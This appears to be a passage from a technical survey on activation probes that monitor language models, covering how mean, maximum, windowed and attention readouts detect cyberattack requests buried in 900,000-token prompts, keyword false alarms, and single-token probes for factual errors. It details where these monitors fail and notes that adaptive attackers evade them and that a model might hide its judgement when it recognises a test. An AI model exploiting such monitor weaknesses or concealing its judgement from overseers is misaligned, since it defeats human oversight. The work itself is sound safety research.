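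A sequence-aware probe can still rely on surface cues. If "emergency" predicts the label in the training data, a recurrent network can learn that as easily as a classifier that uses an average. It can also learn shortcuts that an average might miss, such as a stock opening phrase or the position of a disclaimer. Classifiers based on short word sequences already use local order, and they are among the baselines a probe has to beat. Wilson and Akrout's transition classifier, which can use order, may have relied on surface cues like these in the summary test.

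Order could help in cases like the lamp instructions, but only if the training data contain both arrangements with different labels. Probe performance also depends heavily on the data. In the AI Liar test, the answers are identical, so their wording provides no cues, yet a mean probe that cannot use the order of the states still reached 99.2%. In Roleplaying, where the answers differed, the same family of probes reached only about 70%.

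## Signals confined to a few tokens

A harmful request can be a tiny part of a long text. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack may paste 50 tokens of instructions into a prompt containing 900,000 tokens of ordinary code. A wrong date in a long answer poses the same problem on a smaller scale. In both cases only a few tokens carry evidence, and the readout has to detect it despite the noise from all the others.

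### How length dilutes the evidence

Suppose a linear probe's token scores have mean $m$ at the $k$ tokens of the harmful passage and 0 everywhere else, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. By the formula in the previous section, the average over all $n$ tokens separates harmful from harmless texts by $km/\sqrt n$ standard deviations. With $k=50$ and $m=2$, this is about 7 for a text of 200 tokens and about 0.1 for one of 900,000, so the AUROC of the average falls from nearly 100% to 53%. The separation is also small for a 500-token answer if only three of its tokens are wrong, at $6/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.27$.

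Taking the maximum of the token scores avoids the averaging, but noise also produces high scores. An ordinary token exceeds a level $x$ with probability below $e^{-x^2/2}$, so fewer than $n e^{-x^2/2}$ ordinary tokens exceed it on average. That bound drops to 1 at

$$x = \sqrt{2\ln n},$$

which is 3.3 for 200 tokens and 5.2 for 900,000. The largest noise score usually lies somewhat below this ceiling, at around 2.7 and 4.8. A single token with a score of 2 is lost in either text. The highest of 50 such tokens is typically about 4.2, which is enough to stand out among 200 tokens but not among 900,000.

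A window of 50 tokens that covers the passage exactly has an average score of 2 and noise of $1/\sqrt{50}$, so it is $2\sqrt{50} \approx 14$ standard deviations above zero. The largest noise among the roughly 900,000 such windows seldom exceeds 5.2 standard deviations. The window doesn't have to be the same length as the passage. The average score in a window of width $T$ is $m\sqrt T$ standard deviations above zero if the window is shorter than the passage and $km/\sqrt T$ if it is longer, which is above 5.2 for any width from 7 to about 360 tokens.

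### If the tokens are scattered

The window succeeds only because the 50 tokens are adjacent. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study the case in which the informative items are scattered at random. They write the fraction of informative items as $n^{-\beta}$ and the strength of each as $m = \sqrt{2r\ln n}$. A larger $\beta$ means a rarer signal, and $r=1$ means that a typical informative item reaches the noise ceiling. The statistician Yuri Ingster had found the boundary between what is possible and impossible:

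$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12, & \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34,\\[2pt] \big(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\big)^2, & \tfrac34 < \beta < 1. \end{cases}$$

As $n$ grows, the best test's error rates go to zero if $r$ is above $\rho^*(\beta)$, while every test becomes no better than guessing if $r$ is below it.

For 50 tokens in 900,000 with $m=2$, $\beta$ is 0.71 and $r$ is 0.15, below the boundary of 0.21. Each token would need a score of about 2.4. The boundary describes the limit of very large $n$, but a direct calculation for this text gives much the same answer. The total variation distance between the scores of harmful and harmless texts is at most

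$$\tfrac12\sqrt{e^{\,k^2(e^{m^2}-1)/n}-1} \approx 0.20,$$

so no classifier that uses only these scores can be more than 60% accurate on equally common classes. Put the same 50 tokens next to each other and a rolling window makes almost no errors. In this model the position of the scores matters enormously, and a readout that ignores order can't make up for the loss with more parameters or more training.

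Scattered signals can still be detected without using token order if they are stronger or more numerous. The average score works once clearly more than $\sqrt n$ tokens are informative, which is about 950 here. The maximum score is as good as any other test, in the limit of large $n$, when fewer than $n^{1/4}$ tokens are informative, which is about 30. Between these two numbers, the count of fairly high scores is the best evidence. Donoho and Jin's higher criticism statistic compares the number of scores above each threshold with the number expected from noise alone, and takes the largest standardised excess.

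In a simulation of a million scores, a thousand were informative, with a mean of 2.04, and the rest were noise. Noise alone puts about 23 scores above a threshold of 4.07, and the signal adds about 21, which is more than four standard deviations. The signal shifts the average of all the scores by only two standard deviations. The best threshold is about twice the mean of the informative scores because noise is much rarer at that height.

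### Scan statistics

Statisticians call the maximum over windows a scan statistic. *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (2021) derives it from the likelihood. If the passage's place were known, the log-likelihood ratio would be

$$\frac{\big(\sum_{t=i}^{j} s_t\big)^2}{2(j-i+1)},$$

and since it isn't known, one maximises over $i$ and $j$. The sum of scores in a window thus gets divided by the square root of the window's length. Dividing by the length itself, as a rolling mean does, makes no difference while all windows have the same width. With several widths it would favour the shortest windows, because their averages are the noisiest.

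There are about $n^2/2$ possible windows across all widths, and treating each as a separate test would raise the noise ceiling from 5.2 to 7.3. But most windows overlap almost completely with others. *Distribution-Free Detection of Structured Anomalies* (2015) approximates them all with a much smaller family of intervals, which brings the ceiling back to about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. A passage is then detectable if $m\sqrt k$ exceeds that value, the same condition that *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem* (2025) gives for the plain scan.

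A better scan uses a lower threshold for longer windows, because a text contains fewer distinct long windows than short ones. According to *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio* (2011), the best attainable threshold is $\sqrt{2\ln(n/k)}$, or 4.4 for the 50-token passage. The plain scan does almost as well in this case.

The table compares the readouts for 900,000 tokens by the smallest shift $m$ each one needs. The average must move by three standard deviations, while the highest informative token, or a window of the right width, must reach the noise ceiling.

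| Informative tokens, adjacent | Average of all tokens | Maximum token | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,846 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 57 | 2.4 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

These asymptotic results are rough guides. *Calibrating the scan statistic* (Walther and Perry, 2020) shows that results of this kind are too imprecise to rank scan statistics in practice, even for large samples.

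The assumption of independent noise matters more. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.9, the noise in a 50-token average is four times larger, and the passage's average is only 3.6 standard deviations above zero. Among just the 18,000 windows that don't overlap, the largest noise value would be near 4, so the passage would not stand out. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) lists later work on sparse signals in dependent noise. Rare extreme scores are another problem. *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem* shows that tails only slightly heavier than normal can invalidate thresholds for scans over several widths. One remedy is to exclude very short windows, since averaging more tokens makes the noise closer to normal.

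### Attacks in prompts of 900,000 tokens

Kramár and colleagues tested how input length affects real probes in January 2026. Their probes flag requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, not in its outputs. The training set contained 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 conversations that escalate into an attack. For each probe design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

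For the long test prompts, they surrounded ordinary coding requests with related code repositories, to an average length of more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks similarly, placing the harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. They used no long prompts for training or for choosing the threshold, except with one attention probe, which they trained on them.

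| Readout | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| Rolling attention windows (selected) | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 |
| Maximum of moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 13.55 |
| MultiMax, 10 value vectors | 15.31 | 0.4 | 7.76 |
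| MultiMax, 20 value vectors | 9.51 | 0.0 | 82.14 |

The mean probe is only about five points worse than the selected probe on short attacks, but it fails almost completely on long ones, as the dilution formula predicts. The attention probe fails nearly as badly on long attacks, although it can in principle give all its weight to the harmful request. The MultiMax probe with 20 value vectors catches every long attack but also flags 82.14% of harmless long prompts, so a flag from it is very weak evidence of an attack.

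In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts but missed 87.88% of attacks. This contradicts their claim, made when introducing MultiMax, that attention weighting suffers from "overtriggering" on long contexts. It fits the explanation they give next, that a harmful passage gets diluted when it is a small part of a long prompt.

Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but cost 22 times as much, because the stored hidden states don't fit in the processors' memory and have to be moved in and out throughout training. The selected probe was nearly as accurate when trained only on short prompts.

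It is unclear how close the two probes are, because their miss rates on long attacks may come from different test sets. Nearly all the miss rates on long attacks are whole multiples of 1/231, including 3.03% (7 out of 231), but 1.34% is not. It matches 23 out of 1,718, and the paper lists 1,718 long test attacks. The difference between the two probes could also be chance, since 7 misses in 231 gives a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 6%.

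The miss rates also depend on the threshold. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds using a smaller penalty for missed attacks, the selected probe missed 9.96% of long attacks, with 0.37% false alarms. The attention probe missed 92.21% and the mean probe 100%, both with no false alarms. A lower threshold for long prompts might catch some of the missed attacks, but the paper gives no AUROC for long prompts, so we can't tell how many.

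Kramár and colleagues rank their probes by a single test error, but the published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the stated 5. With the stated weights, the errors would rise from 6.18% to about 12.3% for the mean probe, from 3.53% to about 7.3% for the attention probe, from 2.64% to about 4.2% for the selected probe, and from 2.38% to about 3.9% for the long-trained attention probe. The ranking would stay the same, but the gaps would be wider.

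The training set-up may also have hurt the linear mean probe. Kramár and colleagues had tuned it for much larger probes, so on a collection of public datasets it gave linear probes a median AUROC 13 to 14 points below that of ordinary logistic regression. Better training might have improved the probe's results on short attacks, but it wouldn't remove the factor of $\sqrt n$.

Attackers who adapt their wording to a detector can still evade all of these probes at appreciable rates.

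### Why training on short prompts misleads a probe

The attention probe's failure follows from its formula. Suppose the $k$ tokens of the harmful passage have an attention score $g$ higher than all the others, before the exponential. Their share of the total weight is

$$\frac{k e^{g}}{k e^{g} + (n-k)}.$$

For $k=50$ and $g=3$, the passage's share of the weight is 87% in a text of 200 tokens and 0.1% in one of 900,000. To get half the weight in the long text, the passage would need $g = \ln(n/k) \approx 9.8$. Training on short prompts does little to push the gap that high, because a gap of 3 already gives the passage most of the weight. Training on long prompts does push it higher, which is presumably why the same design worked after such training. The variant of Meyoyan and Del Corro couldn't learn so large a gap from any data, because it limits the ratio between any two weights to about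 7.4. Under that limit, the 50 tokens would never get more than about 0.04% of the weight in the long text.

Maxima have the reverse problem, because they rise with the length of the text even when it contains no attack. The maximum expected from noise alone rises from 3.3 to 5.2 standard deviations of a token score as the text grows from 200 to 900,000 tokens. MultiMax adds up one maximum for each value vector, so its total rises by about 20 standard deviations with 10 vectors and about 40 with 20. A threshold chosen on short prompts may therefore be too low for long ones. Averaging over windows of ten tokens reduces both the noise and the rise by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, which would help to explain why the selected probe raises few false alarms.

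Length can't be the whole explanation. Kramár and colleagues also tested a probe that was trained with rolling windows but used token maxima at test time. It flagged only 1.85% of harmless long prompts and missed 1.73% of the attacks, so training must also affect how many isolated high scores a probe produces. Results for token maxima varied widely between random starting points, so any single table row for that method is less reliable.

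### One misleading token

A readout that responds to a few tokens can raise a false alarm when those tokens are harmless. In one test-set prompt, a novelist asks for names of fictional diseases and suggests "Neo-Ebola". Probes trained to detect requests for help with biological weapons may give that token a very high score.

Suppose the keyword in the novelist's text scores 15 and its neighbours score 0, while every token in a harmful passage scores 2. Taking the maximum ranks the novelist's text far above the harmful passage. A plain average over a ten-token window ranks them correctly, giving 1.5 to the novelist's text and 2 to the harmful passage. Attention weights inside the window can undo this. If the keyword's attention score is 3 higher than its neighbours', the keyword gets 69% of the weight, and the novelist's window scores about 10.

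He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, published in April, try to remove such false alarms by changing how the probe learns. Their probes classify whole exchanges between a user and an assistant, with one label per exchange. They start from the sliding-window probe of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which averages scores over 16 tokens and, in training, gives the highest windows most of the weight. He and colleagues instead average the eight highest windows and train on that average:

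$$z = \frac1K\sum_{t\in\mathcal T_K} \bar z_t, \qquad K=8,$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the mean score of the window ending at token $t$ and $\mathcal T_K$ contains the $K$ highest windows.

He and colleagues also add a penalty for uneven window scores. The penalty is the weighted variance of the scores, where each window has weight $p_t = \sigma(\bar z_t/2)$. It applies only to harmless exchanges, since a harmful one may well contain a few bad passages among innocent ones. If nine windows score −4 and one scores +4, the weighted variance is about 16, and it drops to zero if the probe learns to score the tenth window like the rest. They multiply the penalty by 0.01, so the correction is mild.

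The main measure is the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale. A random classifier scores about 2%. The table gives average scores, in per cent, over two biological test sets.

| Readout in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of attention windows (Kramár and colleagues' design) | 56.50 | 55.23 | 73.20 |
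| Window means, highest weighted most | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 |
| Average of eight highest window means | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 |
| The same, with variance penalty | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 |

Most of the gain comes from averaging the top eight windows, which adds 12 to 17 points. The penalty adds another two to three. Ordinary AUROC rises only slightly, from 97.40% to 98.21% on Llama.

The first test set combines attacks with harmless everyday chats, and most of the probes do well on it. With Llama, Kramár and colleagues' design scores 93.41% and the new method 96.00%. With Qwen3, a plain mean scores slightly higher than the new method. The differences are large on the second set, Bio-Conv, in which the harmful and harmless conversations are both about biology and share the same vocabulary. Kramár and colleagues' design, which worked best for an attack buried in unrelated code, scores only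 19.58% on this set with Llama, compared with 68.29% for the new method.

The gains are smaller on chemical weapons. With Llama, the score rises from 78.93% to 80.96% with the top eight windows and to 81.68% with the penalty, but repeated training runs vary by up to 2.8 points. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges as well removed its benefit. He and colleagues also compared values of $K$ and other settings on the test sets themselves, and the values they adopted scored best in those comparisons. They mostly ran the earlier designs with the settings from those designs' own papers, so some of the advantage may come from tuning.

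He and colleagues attribute the gain to requiring several windows to support an alarm, but their windows overlap. A window starts at every token, so a single keyword appears in 16 of them, and all eight of the highest-scoring windows can contain it. A token with a score of 80 among neighbours at zero would raise each of those windows' scores to 5 and set off the alarm alone. The change makes it harder for one narrow peak to dominate training, but it doesn't guarantee separate pieces of evidence, as windows that don't overlap would.

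Spreading the evidence also helps only up to a point. Performance improved when $K$ rose from 4 to 8 but fell at 16, where weak windows began to dilute the strong ones.

To test how probes respond to keywords, He and colleagues generated 448 harmless prompts around dangerous biological terms, such as crossword clues, spelling corrections and questions about word origins. Every probe did worse on them than on the ordinary test sets. The new method beat the earlier sliding-window probe by 1.5 points of AUROC on one language model and 2.7 on another, and came second on both. Most probes also flagged a player who wanted advice on spreading a virus in the game Plague Inc. In that case, several suspicious words appear together with their usual meanings, so a wider window only collects more of them.

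### Weighting, training data and order

Ignoring token order doesn't by itself explain why the mean and attention probes failed on long attacks, although both ignore it and the selected rolling-window probe doesn't. The attention probe that failed missed 87.88% of these attacks, while one with the same order-blind formula missed 1.34% after training on long prompts gave it different weights.

Kramár and colleagues also searched for a better probe with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. The resulting probe uses the highest and lowest value of each feature across all tokens, so it also ignores token order. It missed 4.76% of long attacks, with 1.72% false alarms. When the researchers resampled their training runs, the selected window probe beat it only 51% of the time. The search used some long prompts to rank candidate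 designs, so the probe's design did not depend on short prompts alone. Still, these two results suggest that token order contributes little, as does the probe that performed well after token maxima replaced its windows.

A classifier that can use token order is still vulnerable to dilution. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a full language model instructed to detect attacks, missed 11.37% of the short ones and 55.41% of the long ones. Keywords mislead such models too. He et al. fine-tuned a language model as a classifier, and its accuracy on the keyword prompts fell about as much as that of the probes. These false alarms come from token scores that respond more to a word's topic than to the user's purpose. Averaging each score with its neighbours can hide an isolated error of this kind, in which case the improvement over taking the maximum comes from better weighting.

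Ignoring token order would be the real cause if each harmful token were too weak to stand out by itself, as in the model with 50 scores of 2. That doesn't seem to be true of the attacks in Kramár and colleagues' long prompts, because probes that take a maximum and ignore order detected nearly all of them. A request such as "execute a SQL injection attack" probably produces some very high token scores, and each token's hidden state already contains information about the words before it.

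Order is more likely to matter in conversations that turn harmful over several turns. The selected probe missed 26.25% of them, and the attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29.34%. The moving average missed only 5.41%, but it flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about security. The training set had just 41 escalating conversations, so these errors could as easily come from a lack of examples.

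## Reading a single position

The only wrong token in "She was born in 2002." may be "02". For an output this short, a designer could score only one hidden state. This needs no pooling rule or window, but it works only if the chosen state contains the evidence of the error.

### Access and storage

In a causal model, only the last token has access to the whole output, which is the argument for reading its state, but that state need not contain a judgement of the output. Training shapes each state to predict the next token and to supply information that later tokens can retrieve through attention. Because later tokens can attend to the answer directly, training does little to encourage copying a judgement of it into every state that follows.

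Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, found signs of this. Their probes generally improved towards the last layers on answers of about 15 characters, but an intermediate layer was more often the best on answers of about 100 characters. They attribute this to the final layers predicting the next token, which in a longer answer usually depends on grammar or wording rather than on whether the answer is true.

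Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and a chatbot replies, "Good question! The capital of Australia is Sydney. I hope that helps." If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the reply has 15 tokens, and a probe could read a state at four places.

| Position | In the example | What the model has to predict there |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The marker that opens the chatbot's turn | "Good" |
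| Answer token | "Sydney" | A full stop |
| Last output token | The final full stop | The end of the reply |
| End of an added prompt | After "Is this answer correct? Yes or no?" | "Yes" or "No" |

The reply would end in the same way if it had named Canberra, so predicting the next token does not require the model to separate the two cases at the final full stop. Some invented numbers illustrate how much this can weaken a probe that reads only that position. Suppose that, along the probe's direction, the state at the answer token averages +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, with noise of standard deviation 1. The AUROC there is $\Phi(2/\sqrt2) \approx 92\%$. If attention carries a fifth of this value to the final full stop, and that state adds its own noise of the same size, the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.4 and the AUROC falls to 61%. Averaging all 15 states gives only 64% if the 14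 states other than the answer token's add only noise.

A real model may carry over much more than a fifth. If its training included replies that correct themselves, the token after "Sydney." might be "Sorry", and predicting that would require a judgement at the full stop.

### Tests on short factual answers

Early studies mostly read the last token. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained small neural networks on hidden states to detect false statements. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, say this method achieved significant accuracy on data unlike the training set. According to Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, the statements were not the model's own output. The result therefore applies to text that a model reads,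 and the hidden states could look different when the model makes its own mistakes.

Kossen and colleagues worked with a model's own answers, but changed the label. For each question they sampled ten answers and put two in the same group if each implied the other. With $p_k$ as the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

Ten answers that all name Canberra have an entropy of 0, seven for Canberra and three for Sydney have 0.61, and ten different cities have 2.30. A linear probe then learns to predict, from one state of a single answer, whether the entropy is high or low. Training does not require a key of correct answers, and the trained probe needs only one pass.

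These probes predicted the entropy label with AUROCs between 70% and 95% from the last answer token, and only slightly less well from the last prompt token. Kossen and colleagues suspect that on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the probe for one model mainly recognised yes-or-no questions, which have few possible answers, rather than uncertainty. In a better test of whether the probe tracks uncertainty, they gave the model a passage containing the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's scores fell too, although the probe had never been trained on prompts with such passages.

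The entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on correctness when the test questions came from the training datasets. On new datasets, the entropy probes were ahead by 7.7 to 10.5 points of AUROC for short answers, and by 2.2 and 6.2 points for full-sentence answers. (Kossen and colleagues describe the training split in two ways, as training on a single dataset and as training on all but one.) Sampling ten answers and measuring their entropy still worked better than the probes. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which uses the probes on answers based on retrieved documents, reports that replacing sampling with the probes lowers precision by about 10%.

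Orgad and colleagues tested the choice of token more directly. They had four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets, with no limit on answer length. They excluded refusals and trained a linear probe at each token position, choosing the best layer for each. They define the exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. The table gives AUROC in per cent for two of the models. Winobias tests whether a model resolves pronouns without relying on gender stereotypes.

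| Position | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama-3, TriviaQA | Llama-3, Winobias | Llama-3, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 76 | 82 | 72 | 77 | 80 | 72 |
| Last output token | 71 | 82 | 74 | 81 | 86 | 82 |
| Last exact answer token | 85 | 92 | 92 | 83 | 93 | 95 |

The answer token gave the best results in every case, but its lead over the last output token ranged from 2 to 18 points. With Mistral on TriviaQA, the last output token did even worse than the last prompt token, which comes before the model has generated any of its answer. The token right after the answer did about as well as the answer token itself. Over the whole text, the signal was strong at the end of the prompt, weakened as the response began, peaked at the answer, then dropped and partly recovered at the end.

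Selecting the informative token helps regardless of what the detector reads there, so part of the gain does not depend on hidden states. A simple baseline takes the lowest score that the model gave to any token it wrote. Restricting this minimum to the answer tokens raised the baseline's AUROC from 63% to 75% on TriviaQA with Mistral, and from 51% to 71% on Math. Selecting a token is an extreme case of better weighting and does not use the order of the states.

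The probes transferred poorly. When Orgad and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, most AUROCs exceeded 50%, but they had replaced any score below 50% with 100% minus that score. Few of the transferred probes beat the token-score baseline, which needs no training. Transfer worked mainly between tasks that draw on similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions.

### Where the signal at the answer token comes from

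A state at the answer token could reflect the question, the answer or how well they fit together. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tried to separate these sources in 12 models and four question-answering datasets. They stopped all later tokens from attending to the question's key words, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", and checked whether the probe's prediction flipped. They call an example question-anchored if the prediction flipped and answer-anchored if it did not.

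This sorting guarantees that the two groups respond differently to the blocking, so the evidence has to come from other interventions. Luo and colleagues replaced the question's subject with one from another question. Predictions flipped much more often in the question-anchored group than in the answer-anchored group, and replacing random words had less effect. They also ran the model on the answer alone, and the answer-anchored predictions barely changed. A stable prediction may still be wrong, for example if the probe is responding to a type of name that often appears in wrong answers.

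The question-anchored examples tended to involve well-known subjects and correct answers, while the answer-anchored examples tended to involve obscure subjects. So for familiar facts, the state at "Sydney" is informative largely because it also depends on "Australia".

### Predicting correctness from the question alone

In the table above, probes on the last prompt token reached AUROCs of 72% to 82% before the model had written anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, examined this signal in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe read the state at the end of the question, and its direction was the difference between the average states for correctly and incorrectly answered questions. For comparison, they trained a classifier on embeddings of the question text, and they also asked each model to state its confidence.

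They trained the probe and the text classifier on TriviaQA. The table gives average AUROCs over the six models, calculated from the published results.

| Test questions | Hidden state | Text embedding | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78% | 81% | 57% |
| Birth years of notable people | 75% | 66% | 58% |
| Countries of cities | 84% | 68% | 63% |
| Simple arithmetic | 83% | 44% | 61% |
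| Olympic gold medals | 66% | 61% | 55% |
| GSM8K, word problems in mathematics | 56% | 57% | 54% |

On TriviaQA itself, the text of the question was enough, without access to the model. The hidden state did better on new kinds of questions, which suggests that it contains information about the model's own abilities as well as the topic. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues write that it beat both baselines everywhere except on GSM8K, but their table has two more exceptions. One model's text classifier did better on the medals, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama's stated confidence did better on arithmetic, at 91% against 84%.

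The near-chance result on GSM8K is a failure of transfer, since probes trained on a dataset's own questions did reasonably well on all six datasets. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on mathematics and programming problems, and reached AUROCs of 64% to 85% on mathematics and 67% to 91% on code. Word frequencies explain much of the success on code. A classifier that used only the words of the problem scored 86% for the model whose probe reached 91%, and it beat the probe by two points for another model.

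The signal weakened when the model reasoned longer after the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how long it reasons before it answers. In this experiment, the label was whether the most frequent of five answers was correct.

| Reasoning | Problems solved | Linear probe, AUROC | Small neural network, AUROC | Word frequencies, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 78% | 79% | 68% |
| Medium | 91.4% | 70% | 67% | 63% |
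| High | 92.0% | 64% | 76% | 58% |

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude from the last row that the signal survives long reasoning in a form that a linear probe can't detect, but the numbers are too noisy to support this. Each is an average over three datasets, one of which, AIME-2025, has only 30 problems, and a 92% success rate leaves the probe few failures to learn from. The simpler explanation is that the outcome of many problems is still undetermined at the end of the prompt and is decided during the long chain of reasoning.

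The state at that point also contains information about how difficult a problem is for people. On competition problems with known results for school students, the linear probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the difficulty for students, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, that success rate was estimated from only five answers per problem, and this noise in the labels lowers the correlation.

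### One question and many possible answers

A probe that reads only the prompt gives the same score to every answer the model might write. This doesn't limit its accuracy if the model always outputs the most probable token, because the question then determines the answer and its label. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues generated answers this way, as did Orgad and colleagues when they compared positions, so a question-only probe could in principle be perfect in these experiments. If probes do better at the answer token than at the last prompt token, the improvement must therefore come from the computation the model performs between the two, not from information missing from the prompt.

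Chatbots usually sample, however, and chance then affects the label. Let $s(q)$ be the probability that the model answers question $q$ correctly. The best that a question-only probe can do is to output $s(q)$. Suppose half the questions have $s = 0.9$ and half have $s = 0.1$. A correct answer comes from an easy question 90% of the time, and a wrong answer comes from a hard one equally often. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

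$$0.9 \times 0.9 + \tfrac12\,(0.9\times0.1 + 0.1\times0.9) = 90\%.$$

With rates of 0.7 and 0.3, the same calculation gives 70%, and training cannot raise it. Among the answers to one question, the AUROC is always 50%.

A probe at the answer token doesn't have this limit. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one their probe scored highest, whereas a question-only probe would have had to pick at random. Their method raised Mistral's accuracy on all three datasets they tried. The gains reached 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the correct answer, for instance because it gave two answers at similar rates.

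Semantic entropy is also a property of the question. A probe that predicts it can indicate that the model's answers to a question vary, but one of those answers may well be right. The probe will also tend to miss an error that the model repeats every time, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on hidden states to recognise questions with consistently wrong answers, but the AUROC was only 59% to 67%.

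This is no drawback for decisions about the question as a whole, such as choosing which of several models should receive a problem, because that choice has to come before any answer exists. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to make this choice, and on one mathematics dataset they matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

### Errors that are already in the prompt

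A prompt may also contain an error made earlier in the conversation. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (August 2026) planted wrong intermediate results in multi-step arithmetic problems. In some problems, an earlier assistant turn gave a number ten times too large, and in others it gave hours instead of minutes. The probes read the conversation up to the point where the model had to continue, and the labels marked whether that conversation contained a planted error. The probes therefore classified prompts rather than the outputs that followed.

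In five small-model configurations, last-token probes reached AUROCs of 98.5% to 99.4%, and probes on the average state reached 98.0% to 99.7%. The two never differed by more than half a percentage point in the same model. Both scored so close to perfect that the experiment provides little evidence for preferring either readout.

The input-layer results suggest that the task is easy partly because individual tokens reveal the error. The last-token probe scored exactly 50% there, as it must if every prompt ends with the same token, while the mean probe scored about 91%. Goel and colleagues attribute the mean probe's success to later tokens that carry the network's processing of the error, but the network has not processed anything at the input layer. The average there is a bag of words, so the probe must be detecting the error from the wrong numbers and units themselves. Deeper layers contain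 more information than this, since probes trained on four kinds of error scored at least 91.6% on the fifth.

The same probes performed at about chance when predicting whether a planted error would spoil a final answer that the model otherwise got right, with AUROCs of 47% to 53%. Goel and colleagues call this a gap between detecting an error and foreseeing failure, but they had trained the probes only to detect errors. The sample was also small. The percentages for one model imply that it attempted 86 problems and solved 25 without a planted error, so an error could spoil at most 25 answers in each condition. A standard approximation then gives a 95% interval of at least ±10 points around chance.

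### Asking for a judgement

Designers can avoid the conflict with next-token prediction by creating a position where the next token is a verdict on the passage. Tillman and Mossing, of OpenAI, asked GPT-4o a yes-or-no question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence. They then trained a linear probe on the model's state at the last token before the reply. To predict "Yes" or "No", the model has to gather the relevant evidence from the passage at that token.

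Reading the model's reply is easier because it requires no training, but it can fail badly. Orgad and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were true. The probability of "true" separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 73% for Llama-3 on TriviaQA, but only 45% and 48% for Mistral on Winobias and Math.

Tillman and Mossing compared the two approaches on moderation, film reviews and SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions chosen because GPT-4o tends to get them wrong. The moderation data include both single messages and whole conversations. With few labelled examples, probes applied after an added question clearly outperformed probes on the last token of the plain passage, but the gap narrowed as the training set grew. On SimpleQA, both kinds of probe were much better than the model's own yes-or-no verdict, and adding that verdict as an input to the probe barely improved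 the results.

The SimpleQA result is weak evidence that a probe can judge individual answers. Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers per question and kept only the questions where all five were right or all five were wrong. Every answer to a question therefore had the same label, and a probe could succeed by detecting which questions the model can answer. They put all of a question's answers in either the training or the test data, so the probe couldn't succeed just by memorising questions.

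Adding a question requires running the model over the passage again, so the method is no longer single-pass. Putting the question after the passage takes less compute when there are several questions, because the model can process the passage once and then only the few tokens of each new question. Placing a question before the passage as well helped only slightly. Tillman and Mossing also warn that a model with bad intentions might recognise the question as a test and hide its judgement. A probe that only reads the states of the original run doesn't give the model this cue.

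### Conditions for using one state

The position must be known in advance or easy to find, as the ends of the prompt and the output always are. To find the answer token, Orgad and colleagues used a language model to extract the answer from the text. This adds a call to a second model, which is unnecessary if the output has a fixed format, such as a form with one field for a date. A probe that learns its own weights could locate the token without this help, as Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe sometimes did on sycophantic replies.

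The output should also contain just one claim to judge. A biography with a correct birthplace and a wrong birth year has two answer tokens with different labels, and the long answers in the next section may contain dozens. Length is a separate problem, since last-token probes do poorly on reasoning traces, which can run to thousands of tokens. The "long" answers of Kossen and colleagues were single sentences.

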